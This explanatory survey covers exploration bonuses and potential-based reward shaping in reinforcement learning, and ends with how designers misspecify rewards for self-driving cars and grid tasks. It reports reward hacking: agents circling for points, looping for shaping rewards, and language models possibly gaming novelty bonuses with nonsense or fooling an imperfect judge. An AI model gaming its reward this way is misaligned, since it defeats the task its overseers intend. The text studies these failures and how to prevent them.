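Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, proved that better learning would not be enough to stop agents from choosing random noise over useful information. They imagine a machine with an alarm that rings once at an unknown time or never. At the start, the agent must make a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, and keeping the display, which shows random digits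 and colours. The agent already knows exactly how random the display is, so it has nothing to learn from watching. Yet a reward for unpredictable observations makes skipping the inspection optimal at every discount factor between 0 and 1. A count-based bonus also makes skipping it optimal over any run of at least 64 steps.

Even a perfect learner would choose the display, so the flaw is in the reward. Viteri and colleagues also show that some rewards avoid this flaw. One is the total information the agent gains about which world it is in, without discounting. If there are finitely many worlds and the agent considers each of them possible, this reward always favours the more informative policy.

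### When danger stays new

On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with random network distillation often kept interacting with dangerous objects after it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and continue to earn a bonus.

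A small exploration bonus has to compete with the task reward while there are points to win, but once the agent has no more points to gain, even a tiny bonus can decide what it does. The argument about fading bonuses applies to the task return, but not to the choice among policies with equal task returns. If the task reward doesn't account for danger, a safe way of waiting and a dangerous one earn the same task return, so the novelty bonus decides between them.

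The researchers had also let the agent's expected bonuses continue past "game over". They reasoned that an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies may become too cautious to try a difficult jump. Without task rewards, agents trained this way did find more rooms. Restarting a game does little harm, but a designer of a real robot would have to account for the damage from a crash.

The return from points still ended when the agent died, as is usual. Otherwise the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a different kind of exploring agent had no penalty for losing a life, and it learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or get back to a room's entrance faster.

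### Do gains on one game carry over?

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Random network distillation, an exploration bonus, raised the average score there from 2,497 to 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. The bonus also raised scores substantially on two other hard games, Venture and Private Eye, but made little difference on Pitfall!, Gravitar and Solaris.

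In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested how much of this progress came from the bonuses. They added different bonuses to the same learning algorithm, tuned each one on Montezuma's Revenge and trained every agent for 200 million frames. On that game, the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy, and the older pseudo-count bonus scored about 5,000 points, matching the newer methods. On the other hard games, the bonuses had no visible advantage, and ε-greedy did better on Gravitar. On easy games, the pseudo-count bonus usually lowered the score, while curiosity and random network distillation only matched ε-greedy.

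Taïga and colleagues only partly tested random network distillation, because they used its bonus without the original method's other techniques and trained for about a tenth as many frames. But later work supports their main conclusion. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) found on 57 games that bonuses often gave the best results on the hard games but significantly worse results on the rest. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes an agent that matched a curiosity method on Montezuma's Revenge by learning a model of the game, without any explicit exploration mechanism.

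Agents can now get high scores on these games. The agent in *First return, then explore* beat the human world record of 1.2 million on Montezuma's Revenge. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) used a novelty bonus to reach superhuman scores on all eight of its hard games. It is harder to get these scores without making the agent worse at tasks that need little exploration.

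### Reducing the bonus when it stops helping

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a small grid to show how an exploration bonus can distract an agent from its task. The agent earns +1 for every step it spends at a spot near the top. A corridor along the bottom has coloured dots that change position in every episode, so they remain a source of bonus. An agent that received this bonus through random network distillation was drawn to the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus.

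The right fixed schedule for shrinking the bonus depends on the task. Chen and colleagues instead train two policies together, one for the task reward alone and one for the task reward plus the bonus. The algorithm gives the task reward more weight when the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the other, and gives the bonus more weight when that policy earns more. In the grid, the bonus had more weight at first and less once the agent had found the spot near the top.

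Across 61 Atari games, an agent with the ordinary bonus had a 0.49 probability of beating one without it. With the automatic adjustment, the probability rose to 0.65. The adjusted agent also had a 0.59 probability of beating one whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. In some games, such as Carnival, the best results came from giving the bonus more weight late in training, the opposite of what a fixed schedule does. The gains were less consistent with Pathak's curiosity bonus than with random network distillation, so the method's results still depend on which bonus it adjusts.

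### Bonuses for language models that reason

Developers train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that can be checked, such as mathematics problems. A model may settle early on one style of solution, so several groups in 2025 added exploration bonuses. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) concludes from its experiments that deliberate exploration is a viable way to extend what such models can solve.

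*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for writing text that it considers unlikely. For a response of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the bonus is:

B = −(1/T) × (sum of the log probabilities of the tokens)

B is 0.69 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave each one 0.05. The obvious way to game this bonus is to write improbable nonsense, and *CDE* warns that a model might do so. Nonsense is like a television that the model can switch on for itself, because the model can always produce more of it.

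The safeguard is a cap. If r is the reward for the answer, the model receives:

r + the smaller of αB and |r| / κ

where α scales the bonus and κ sets the cap. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and κ is 2. A correct answer then receives between 1 and 1.5, and a wrong one at most −0.5, so no amount of strange wording can lift a wrong answer above a correct one. If wrong answers earn 0, the cap for them is 0 as well. The bonus then only favours unusual correct answers over ordinary ones, and does nothing for a model that has yet to find a correct answer.

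*Count Counts* (2025) uses a bonus based on estimated counts and faces a similar kind of noise. When solving mathematics problems without tools, a model may write Python code that is never run. The method excludes this code from the bonus as irrelevant. It also limits how much of the text can earn a bonus, because rewarding nearly all of it encourages aimless exploration, and scales down the remaining bonus so that the reward for correct answers dominates.

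These safeguards depend on being able to check the answer. For an essay or advice, the main reward is an imperfect judgement, and a bonus for unusual text could help the model find text that fools the judge. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* leaves open how to encourage exploration in such tasks without also encouraging reward hacking.

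## Which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The corridor robot with a fixed bonus for entering cell B could step back to A and enter B again, collecting the bonus each time. Researchers have found the same kind of loop in much larger tasks.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On each lap it received reward on the half that took it closer to the goal and lost none on the other half.

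A soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) traces this example to Ng and colleagues' 1999 paper.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced.

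The bicycle agent rode in loops because of a shaping reward, which its designers could adjust without changing the task reward. In the boat race, the points were the whole reward. A safe form of shaping can keep an added reward from changing which behaviour is best under the task reward, but if the task reward itself favours circling, the agent will still circle.

### Charging for the way back

Toryn Klassen's lecture slides on the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move between positions to encourage progress.

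A direct ride now returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Rolling back one position loses 1 and coming forward again gains 2, so each detour adds 1 to the return and the agent never has a reason to finish. Discounting prevents this only if it is strong enough. With γ = 0.99 the direct ride is best, but above about 0.995 the agent does better by rolling back and forth forever.

The fix is to subtract 3 from the reward for every move back. To do this, the designer can assign values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal, then add the change in value to the reward for each move. A detour now loses 2, as it did originally. The direct ride still returns 106, compared with 97 without shaping, but every other route from the first position to the goal also gains 9.

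This is potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

### Why the additions cancel

Ng and colleagues proved that a shaping reward of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whichever potential the designer picks. To see why, add up the shaping rewards for a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

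[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last. After N moves, the total is:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded and the task never ends. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including which one is best, and a policy that was within 0.1 of the best is still within 0.1 of it.

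With γ = 1 the first term does not shrink, so the proof must also assume that every policy eventually reaches the same end state, after which there are no more rewards. The last potential is then the same for all policies.

The potential can make learning much easier. Ng and colleagues suggest setting it close to the value of each state under the optimal policy. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, those values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the exit has a potential of 0. The total rewards, including the +1 for leaving, are then:

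| Cell | Potential | Moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | −0.081 (hits the wall) | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.171 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −0.19 | 0 |

Every right move earns 0 and every left move earns less, so an agent that looks only one move ahead chooses correctly.

A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. One of Ng and colleagues' tests used a grid where each move carries a penalty of 1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random direction. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the total reward from there to the goal. In another test, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. A poor estimate can slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best.

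### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a shaping reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least some environments. In Lidayan and colleagues' version of the argument, two routes lead to the same final state, where the agent then stays forever. One is direct and the other passes through an extra state.

With potential-based shaping, the discounted total of the added rewards is the same on both routes. With any other shaping reward, the totals must differ by some amount Δ for some choice of states, because if they never differed, they would define a potential. If the task reward favours the route with less shaping reward by Δ/2, adding the shaping reward makes the other route better by Δ/2.

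For example, suppose the task reward favours the direct route by 0.1, but the detour passes through a cell that gives a fixed bonus of 0.2 on entry. The bonus makes the detour better by 0.1, so it changes the best behaviour even though the agent cannot go round in a loop.

"Necessary" here means necessary for a guarantee that covers every environment and every task reward. Other shaping rewards can still be harmless in particular tasks. A fixed bonus of 0.1 for entering B left the corridor's best policy unchanged because it was too small to make staying worthwhile. A designer who knows the task can use such exceptions, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to the reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies. But checking whether a bonus is small enough usually requires knowing the returns of the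 competing policies, which the designer is training the agent to find out.

### Why a bump penalty fails the test

When a robot hits a wall and stays where it is, its state after the move is the same as before. The potential-based reward for a bump is therefore:

γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = (γ − 1)Φ(s)

When γ = 1, the shaping reward for a bump that leaves the state unchanged is zero for every potential, so potential-based shaping cannot penalise bumps. It can when γ is below 1, but later shaping rewards offset the penalty.

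Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential is 1 at one square beside a wall and 0 everywhere else. Entering the square earns 0.9, each bump there costs 0.1, and leaving costs 1. A robot that enters, bumps twice and leaves receives:

| Move | Added reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the square | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Bump | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| Bump | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| Leave the square | −1 | −0.729 |
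| Total | | 0 |

A robot that enters and leaves without bumping also gets a total of 0, since 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Each bump adds a penalty of 0.1, but it also postpones the leaving penalty of 1 by one move, and discounting reduces that penalty by exactly 0.1. A robot that bumps forever also gets a total of 0, because its discounted penalties add up to 0.9, the amount it received on entering.

An ordinary bump penalty reduces the reward for a bump and leaves the rewards for other moves unchanged. No potential can produce such a penalty. If moving between the wall square W and a neighbouring square V adds no reward in either direction, then Φ(V) = γΦ(W) and Φ(W) = γΦ(V). Together these give Φ(W) = γ²Φ(W). When γ is below 1, Φ(W) must therefore be zero, which makes the bump penalty zero too.

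A designer might instead give wall squares a negative potential to keep the robot away from them. With Φ = −1 and γ = 0.9, entering a wall square adds a reward of −0.9, and each bump adds +0.1. The added rewards still cancel overall, so the optimal policy does not change. But a robot that has just started learning receives a small immediate reward for hitting the wall.

Adding a bump sensor to the state doesn't solve the problem. The designer could lower the potential whenever the sensor is pressed, which would reduce the reward for the first bump, but the robot would regain the lost reward once the sensor was released. A penalty that makes the optimal policy avoid bumps has to change the ranking of policies, and potential-based shaping never does. If collisions matter in themselves, the penalty for them therefore belongs in the task reward, and the designer can add potential-based shaping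 to speed up learning.

### When episodes end

Most training runs end, and the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which ending gives the highest return. Suppose a robot is one move from two exits. The correct exit gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. The wrong exit gives no reward, but the designer has assigned it a potential of 5 because it is close to the goal on the map. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the wrong exit gives a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while the correct one gives 1.

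The remedy is to count the potential as zero whenever an episode ends, wherever the agent is. Forbes and colleagues credit this to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ. In the example, both exits then add nothing, so the correct one is better again.

Under this rule, with γ = 0.9, a constant potential of 1 produces a penalty of 0.1 on every move before the exit, just as an ordinary step penalty would. On the move into the exit, the potential drops to zero and the penalty is 1. This equals the total discounted penalty for continuing forever, so the agent gains nothing by finishing early. An ordinary step penalty has no such larger penalty at the exit, so finishing early reduces the agent's total penalty.

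The potential must also return to zero when an episode ends at a time limit. If the potential was large and negative, this change gives the agent a large reward. An agent that cannot observe the time may attribute that reward to its location when the episode ended.

### The same optimal policy, learned faster or slower

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping but starts with estimates higher by Φ(s).

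In the corridor example, the potential is again the optimal values, γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. An agent with shaping starts with all its estimates at 0. When it hits the wall in A, it receives −0.081, and its estimate for moving left falls to −0.0405. An agent without shaping starts with an estimate of 0.81 for both moves in A. When it hits the wall, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so its estimate for moving left falls halfway there, to 0.7695, which is also a drop of 0.0405.

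The two agents' estimates for both moves at A still differ by 0.81, so they rank the moves and choose in the same way. An agent that stores its estimates in a table therefore gains nothing from potential-based shaping that it couldn't get from the better starting values that Sutton and Barto recommend. Shaping is more useful for neural networks, whose starting estimates are hard to set state by state.

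The link also means that the agent's starting estimates affect how well shaping works. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, so every optimal move earned 0 and every other move earned less. An agent whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, although its results took a while to settle. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps.

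If an agent's value estimates start at 1, every move turns out worse than estimated, including the best one, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. If the estimates start at −1, every move turns out better than estimated, so the agent repeats whichever move it tried first, even if that was a mistake.

Müller and Kudenko's solution is to add the same constant to the potential of every state except the end states. The optimal policy stays the same, but all rewards before the last move shift by a fixed amount b. The first time an agent tries a move, its estimate rises only if the total reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. To put ordinary moves exactly on this line before the original potential is added, the designer sets:

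b = (1 − γ) × starting estimate − usual reward per step

With γ = 0.95, starting estimates of 0 and a reward of −1 per step, b is 1. Lowering every potential by b/(1 − γ), or 20, produces this shift.

The rule was tested in a grid with a potential based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the recommended shift was the only one tested that let the agent learn the best route within 250,000 steps for all three starting estimates. When every step carried a penalty of 1, the agent learned the route very quickly in some runs with the recommended shift and never learned it in others. The lowered potentials added about 20 to the reward for the last move of every episode, including episodes that ran out of time, and some agents kept returning to the place where time had once run out.

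The choice of constant also mattered for neural networks. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright on a cart, the agent learned faster with shifts of zero or below than without shaping. Positive shifts kept its performance near zero. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car loses 1 per step until it gets out of a valley. The agent succeeded reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1, which cancels the step penalty, worked best. The theorem applies to all these shifts, so the differences come entirely from learning.

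No constant fixes every problem. When the potential is positive and γ is below 1, a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the current potential is 50, the agent has to raise the potential by more than 0.505 in one move to earn a positive shaping reward. An agent that progresses steadily but too slowly receives a penalty on every step, even though its policy may be optimal.

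### Taking back an exploration bonus

An exploration bonus usually depends on what the agent has done before, so a potential that depends only on the current state cannot reproduce it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple solution. The agent receives its bonuses as usual, then loses their total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step of the episode.

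Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent earns bonuses of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 on its first three steps, and the episode ends on the fourth. The deduction on the fourth step is:

0.1/0.9³ + 0.05/0.9² + 0.02/0.9 ≈ 0.221

Measured from the start of the episode, the deduction is 0.161, the same as the total for the three bonuses. At any point in the episode, deductions will cancel any later bonuses. The agent will also face the deduction for bonuses it has already collected, but no later action can change that amount, so the bonuses do not affect which action is best. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on actions the agent takes later. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition, but one that rewards "empowerment", the agent's influence over its future states, does not.

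Although the bonuses always cancel, they can still help because the agent receives them long before it learns about the deduction. Forbes and colleagues deliberately put the deduction at the end so that the agent is slow to connect it with the bonuses. This delay can also mislead the agent. Most exploration bonuses are positive, so the final step has a large negative reward, and the agent may at first learn to avoid places near the end of the task. A second version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction is close to zero on average.

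The main test was a small grid in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent sees only part of the grid, earns a reward of 1 at the goal, and has at most 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the current square in that episode, counted separately before and after it picked up the key.

This bonus can make it worthwhile for an agent to delay reaching the goal. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent next to the goal loses 0.005 by waiting one step but gains 0.0125 for a second visit to its square. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it loses 0.01 by waiting and gains only 0.0025.

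In their longer paper, Forbes and colleagues also subtracted each bonus after a fixed number of steps instead of at the end. For a delay of D steps, they subtracted the bonus divided by γᴰ. They proved that a general version of this scheme covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal after training, with the number of training steps needed in brackets.

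| When the agent repays the bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus to repay | 35.9 (2.95 million) | Did not learn |
| Never | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 62.0 (6.07 million) |
| At the end | 37.1 (2.29 million) | Did not learn |
| At the end, with the average subtracted | 36.4 (1.67 million) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |
| Ten steps later | 37.4 (1.01 million) | 37.6 (1.18 million) |
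| One step later | 36.2 (5.39 million) | 35.7 (5.86 million) |

With the larger bonus, an agent that kept it took 62 steps to reach the goal, probably because it collected reward by waiting. Subtracting the bonus after ten steps cut this to about 38 and made learning five times faster. But when the bonus was subtracted at the end, the agent still took 51 steps, and without the averaging it did not learn the task. All the subtraction schemes have the same optimal policy, so the researchers could not use the guarantee to predict which scheme would lead the agent to that policy within 10 million steps.

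Part of the difficulty may be the size of the final deduction. In a 640-step episode with γ = 0.99, the deduction for a first-step bonus is about 615 times as large as the bonus. The deduction's discounted value is correct, but a neural network has to learn from a very large and rare number.

Forbes and colleagues also tested a cliff grid in which the agent did not need a bonus. It found the best route in about 500 episodes without one, but needed about 4,000 to reach similar rewards with random network distillation. Repaying the bonus reduced the distraction, especially with the average subtracted, but still offered no advantage over having no bonus. In the first paper's test on a longer cliff grid, repayment improved returns during training, though no agent settled on a stable policy. In the second paper's version of that grid, the agent without a bonus finished among the best. The benefit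 therefore depends on whether the task needs exploration.

### Counting knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues instead define the state to include everything the agent has observed so far. Two robots in the same cell are then in different states if only one has seen the exit. A potential can depend on this history, so it can reward an agent for having learned something.

One of two proven guarantees concerns meta-learning, in which a designer trains a system to learn well across many tasks. Potential-based shaping on the history always leaves the best learning strategy unchanged, and it is the only form of added reward that does.

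The researchers tested this with two levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and ten pulls per task. Untrained learners switched between the levers too much. With a potential equal to the number of times they had pulled whichever lever paid out first, they learned to settle sooner and still reached the best strategy. When the researchers gave this number directly as a reward, the learners stayed too long with the first lever that paid. Even if that was the poor lever, staying with it earned them more total reward, counting the added reward, whatever the lever paid afterwards.

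The other guarantee covers ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent choosing a policy for the next episode can still favour one that ends with a higher potential, so the leftover term can again affect its choice. Lidayan and colleagues limit this effect by requiring a potential that never falls during training and has an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually level off, and its effect then shrinks like that of a fading bonus. Once the potential can rise by at most ε more, the policy that is best with shaping earns a task return within ε of the best possible.

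The last section's bonus for trying new levers belongs to this family. Its potential is the number of levers tried so far, and γ is 0.9. Once the agent has tried k levers, pulling a new one adds 0.9(k + 1) − k to the reward and pulling an old one adds −0.1k, so a new lever always adds 0.9 more than an old one. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull adds −10, so only the task reward affects which lever is best.

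The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the designer has to add up the shaping rewards the agent would have received in the remaining steps and add the total to the reward for the last step taken. Without this correction, the −10 per pull would act as a penalty on each step, which the agent could avoid by ending the episode early.

Mountain Car gave a more demanding test. The car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, so Lidayan and colleagues tried three rewards based on its distance from the bottom of the valley:

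- Paying for the current distance helped the car climb higher early in training, but it then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward.
- Using the current distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimal policy but did not help the car learn, possibly because it lost the reward each time it rolled back.
- Using the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, helped the car reach the goal sooner and did not lead it to avoid the goal.

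The third reward worked because rolling back doesn't lower the car's record. The reward also stopped mattering once the car could no longer beat that record. These results come from ten runs of each version in one simple environment, so they show that the idea can work but not how often it will.

Lidayan and colleagues also propose redesigning the curiosity reward so that an agent does not watch a noisy television forever. One part of the new reward uses the prediction error of a fixed network as an ordinary potential. The other uses the best accuracy the learning network has achieved so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching random images cannot keep raising that accuracy, and an agent that stays near the television gains nothing extra from the high potential there.

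They object to Forbes and colleagues' deduction because it cancels the whole reward for what an agent learns in one episode, even though that learning remains useful in the next. But their own method, a rising potential, preserves the optimal policy only approximately and only after the potential has levelled off, whereas the deduction preserves it exactly in every episode. In a large environment with much left to discover, the potential may take longer to level off than the time available for training.

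## How do designers set these rewards, and how are mistakes caught?

Potential-based shaping provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but designers of rewards for self-driving cars seem to have made little use of it. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found clear shaping rewards in 13 and arguable ones in two more. The papers' rewards included penalties for changing lanes, straying from the middle of the lane, steering anything but straight ahead and having the turn signal on. A penalty for changing lanes gives the car a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

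The reviewers tried to establish every detail of the reward in ten of the papers. They usually had to write to the researchers, because only one paper fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the rules for ending an episode. Eight of the ten used clear shaping rewards, but none of them separated the shaping from the task reward or guaranteed that the shaping left the optimal policy unchanged.

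### Eight checks on a written reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. Some show that the reward is faulty, and others only give the designer a reason to look more closely.

| Check | Sign of trouble | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The reward encourages a habit, with no guarantee that this is safe | Fault |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two runs in the opposite order to people | Fault |
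| Risk | The reward accepts more danger than people would | Fault |
| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that earns reward | Fault |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no effect on the reward | Warning |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same harm | Warning |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The designer has not written down the whole problem | Warning |

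The reviewers checked whether the rewards ranked outcomes as people would by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car. The reviewers could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven gave the car 1 for each metre of progress, so a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route returned about 501, while staying parked returned 0.

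The same check can expose less obvious faults. Suppose a taxi earns reward for the share of the route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest, although most passengers would much prefer the second. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses such comparisons to score how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. The score can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from what they want.

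### How often may the car crash?

Under two of the nine rewards, a parked car scored higher than one that crashed. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before not driving at all would score higher than driving.

One of the two was for a car turning left across an intersection. The car receives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. The reviewers assume that a successful turn takes four seconds, and that a car that never sets off waits until the 20-second time limit. Without discounting, the returns are:

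- getting across: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- waiting: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If the car gets across with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and waiting are worth the same when:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes in almost one attempt in six. At the break-even point, the car makes 5.06 successful turns for each crash. A turn is about 20 metres long and a crash happens halfway through one, so the car travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 kilometres per crash.

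The step cost contributes to this result by lowering the return from waiting. At intersections where the car's view was blocked, the time limit was 60 seconds, so waiting returns −3. If a successful turn still takes four seconds, the break-even point rises to about one crash in three attempts. A longer time limit therefore raises the crash rate at which turning scores as well as waiting, even though it might seem to let the car be patient.

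The other reward was stricter, with a break-even point of about one kilometre per crash. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Even under the stricter reward, a car could crash at 2,000 times that rate and still break even.

The comparison is rough because the reviewers had to assume route lengths and speeds, and because 20 metres of intersection are more dangerous than 20 metres of open road. But better assumptions are unlikely to close a 2,000-fold gap.

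Raising the crash penalty would fix the reward but could stop the car from learning. The intersection reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to match the drunk teenagers' rate of roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometres. Driving would then be better than waiting only if the car got across more than 99.999% of the time, so a beginner would learn to stay put, like the robots that froze in earlier examples. Knox and colleagues suggest defining the task reward with the true penalty, but starting training with a much smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves. Because the reduction is temporary, the final optimal policy is the intended one.

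### Thirty people and four numbers

The eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had all used trial and error. They chose a reward, trained an agent and adjusted the reward until the agent did well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people design rewards by trial and error.

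The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps, the agent could move, eat or drink. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. Its score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

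The participants were 17 PhD students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour, with a small bonus for the ten best agents. Every available algorithm could learn from the score, so participants could have used it as the reward, but 97% added some shaping.

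Booth and colleagues then computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy scored as well as the best possible one. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half the rewards were misspecified for at least some layouts.

The main cause was that people rated how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that quenching thirst mattered more than quenching hunger. The rewards were:

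| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number looks sensible by itself, but the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent keeps collecting 0.3 there while it goes hungry. If the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance in the smaller grid, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before getting thirsty again. Once thirsty, it loses 1 on nearly every step of the walk back. About 83% of the participants rated each situation by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

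Designing a reward by trial and error can also tailor it to one algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). Noise may explain some of this change, because each reward had only ten runs. But differences for individual rewards held up over many more runs. Agents trained with one reward scored an average of roughly 139,000 with one deep-learning algorithm and 15,000 with another, over 30 runs each.

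Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid for at least the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had discarded did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test is easy to fail, since even the best reward for the algorithm a participant was using could do worse with another. Still, the result shows that a reward's success with one algorithm is weak evidence that the reward itself is good.

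The study's participants were mostly students, who spent an hour on one grid task. It cannot show how often experienced engineers make such mistakes when they have weeks to test a reward, or what happens in tasks where shaping is needed. It also had no comparison group using a different method, so it cannot show that trial and error produces more mistakes than the alternatives. Booth and colleagues could mark the rewards right or wrong only because the task had a known score, which tasks such as driving lack.

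### A limit instead of a price

In these examples, the designer has to guess how large each penalty should be, and guessing gets harder with each penalty added. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. They tried seven penalties for looking away, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and all seven produced agents that met the requirement. When the agent also had to stay off lava 99% of the time, only 2 of 49 combinations of penalties produced agents that met both requirements and did well at the task. When it also had to avoid running out of energy, none of 343 combinations worked.

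The alternative is to state how much of something is allowed and let the algorithm find the price. For collisions, the designer asks for the policy with the highest expected return J_R among those whose expected number of collisions J_C is at most d. The usual method combines the two into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

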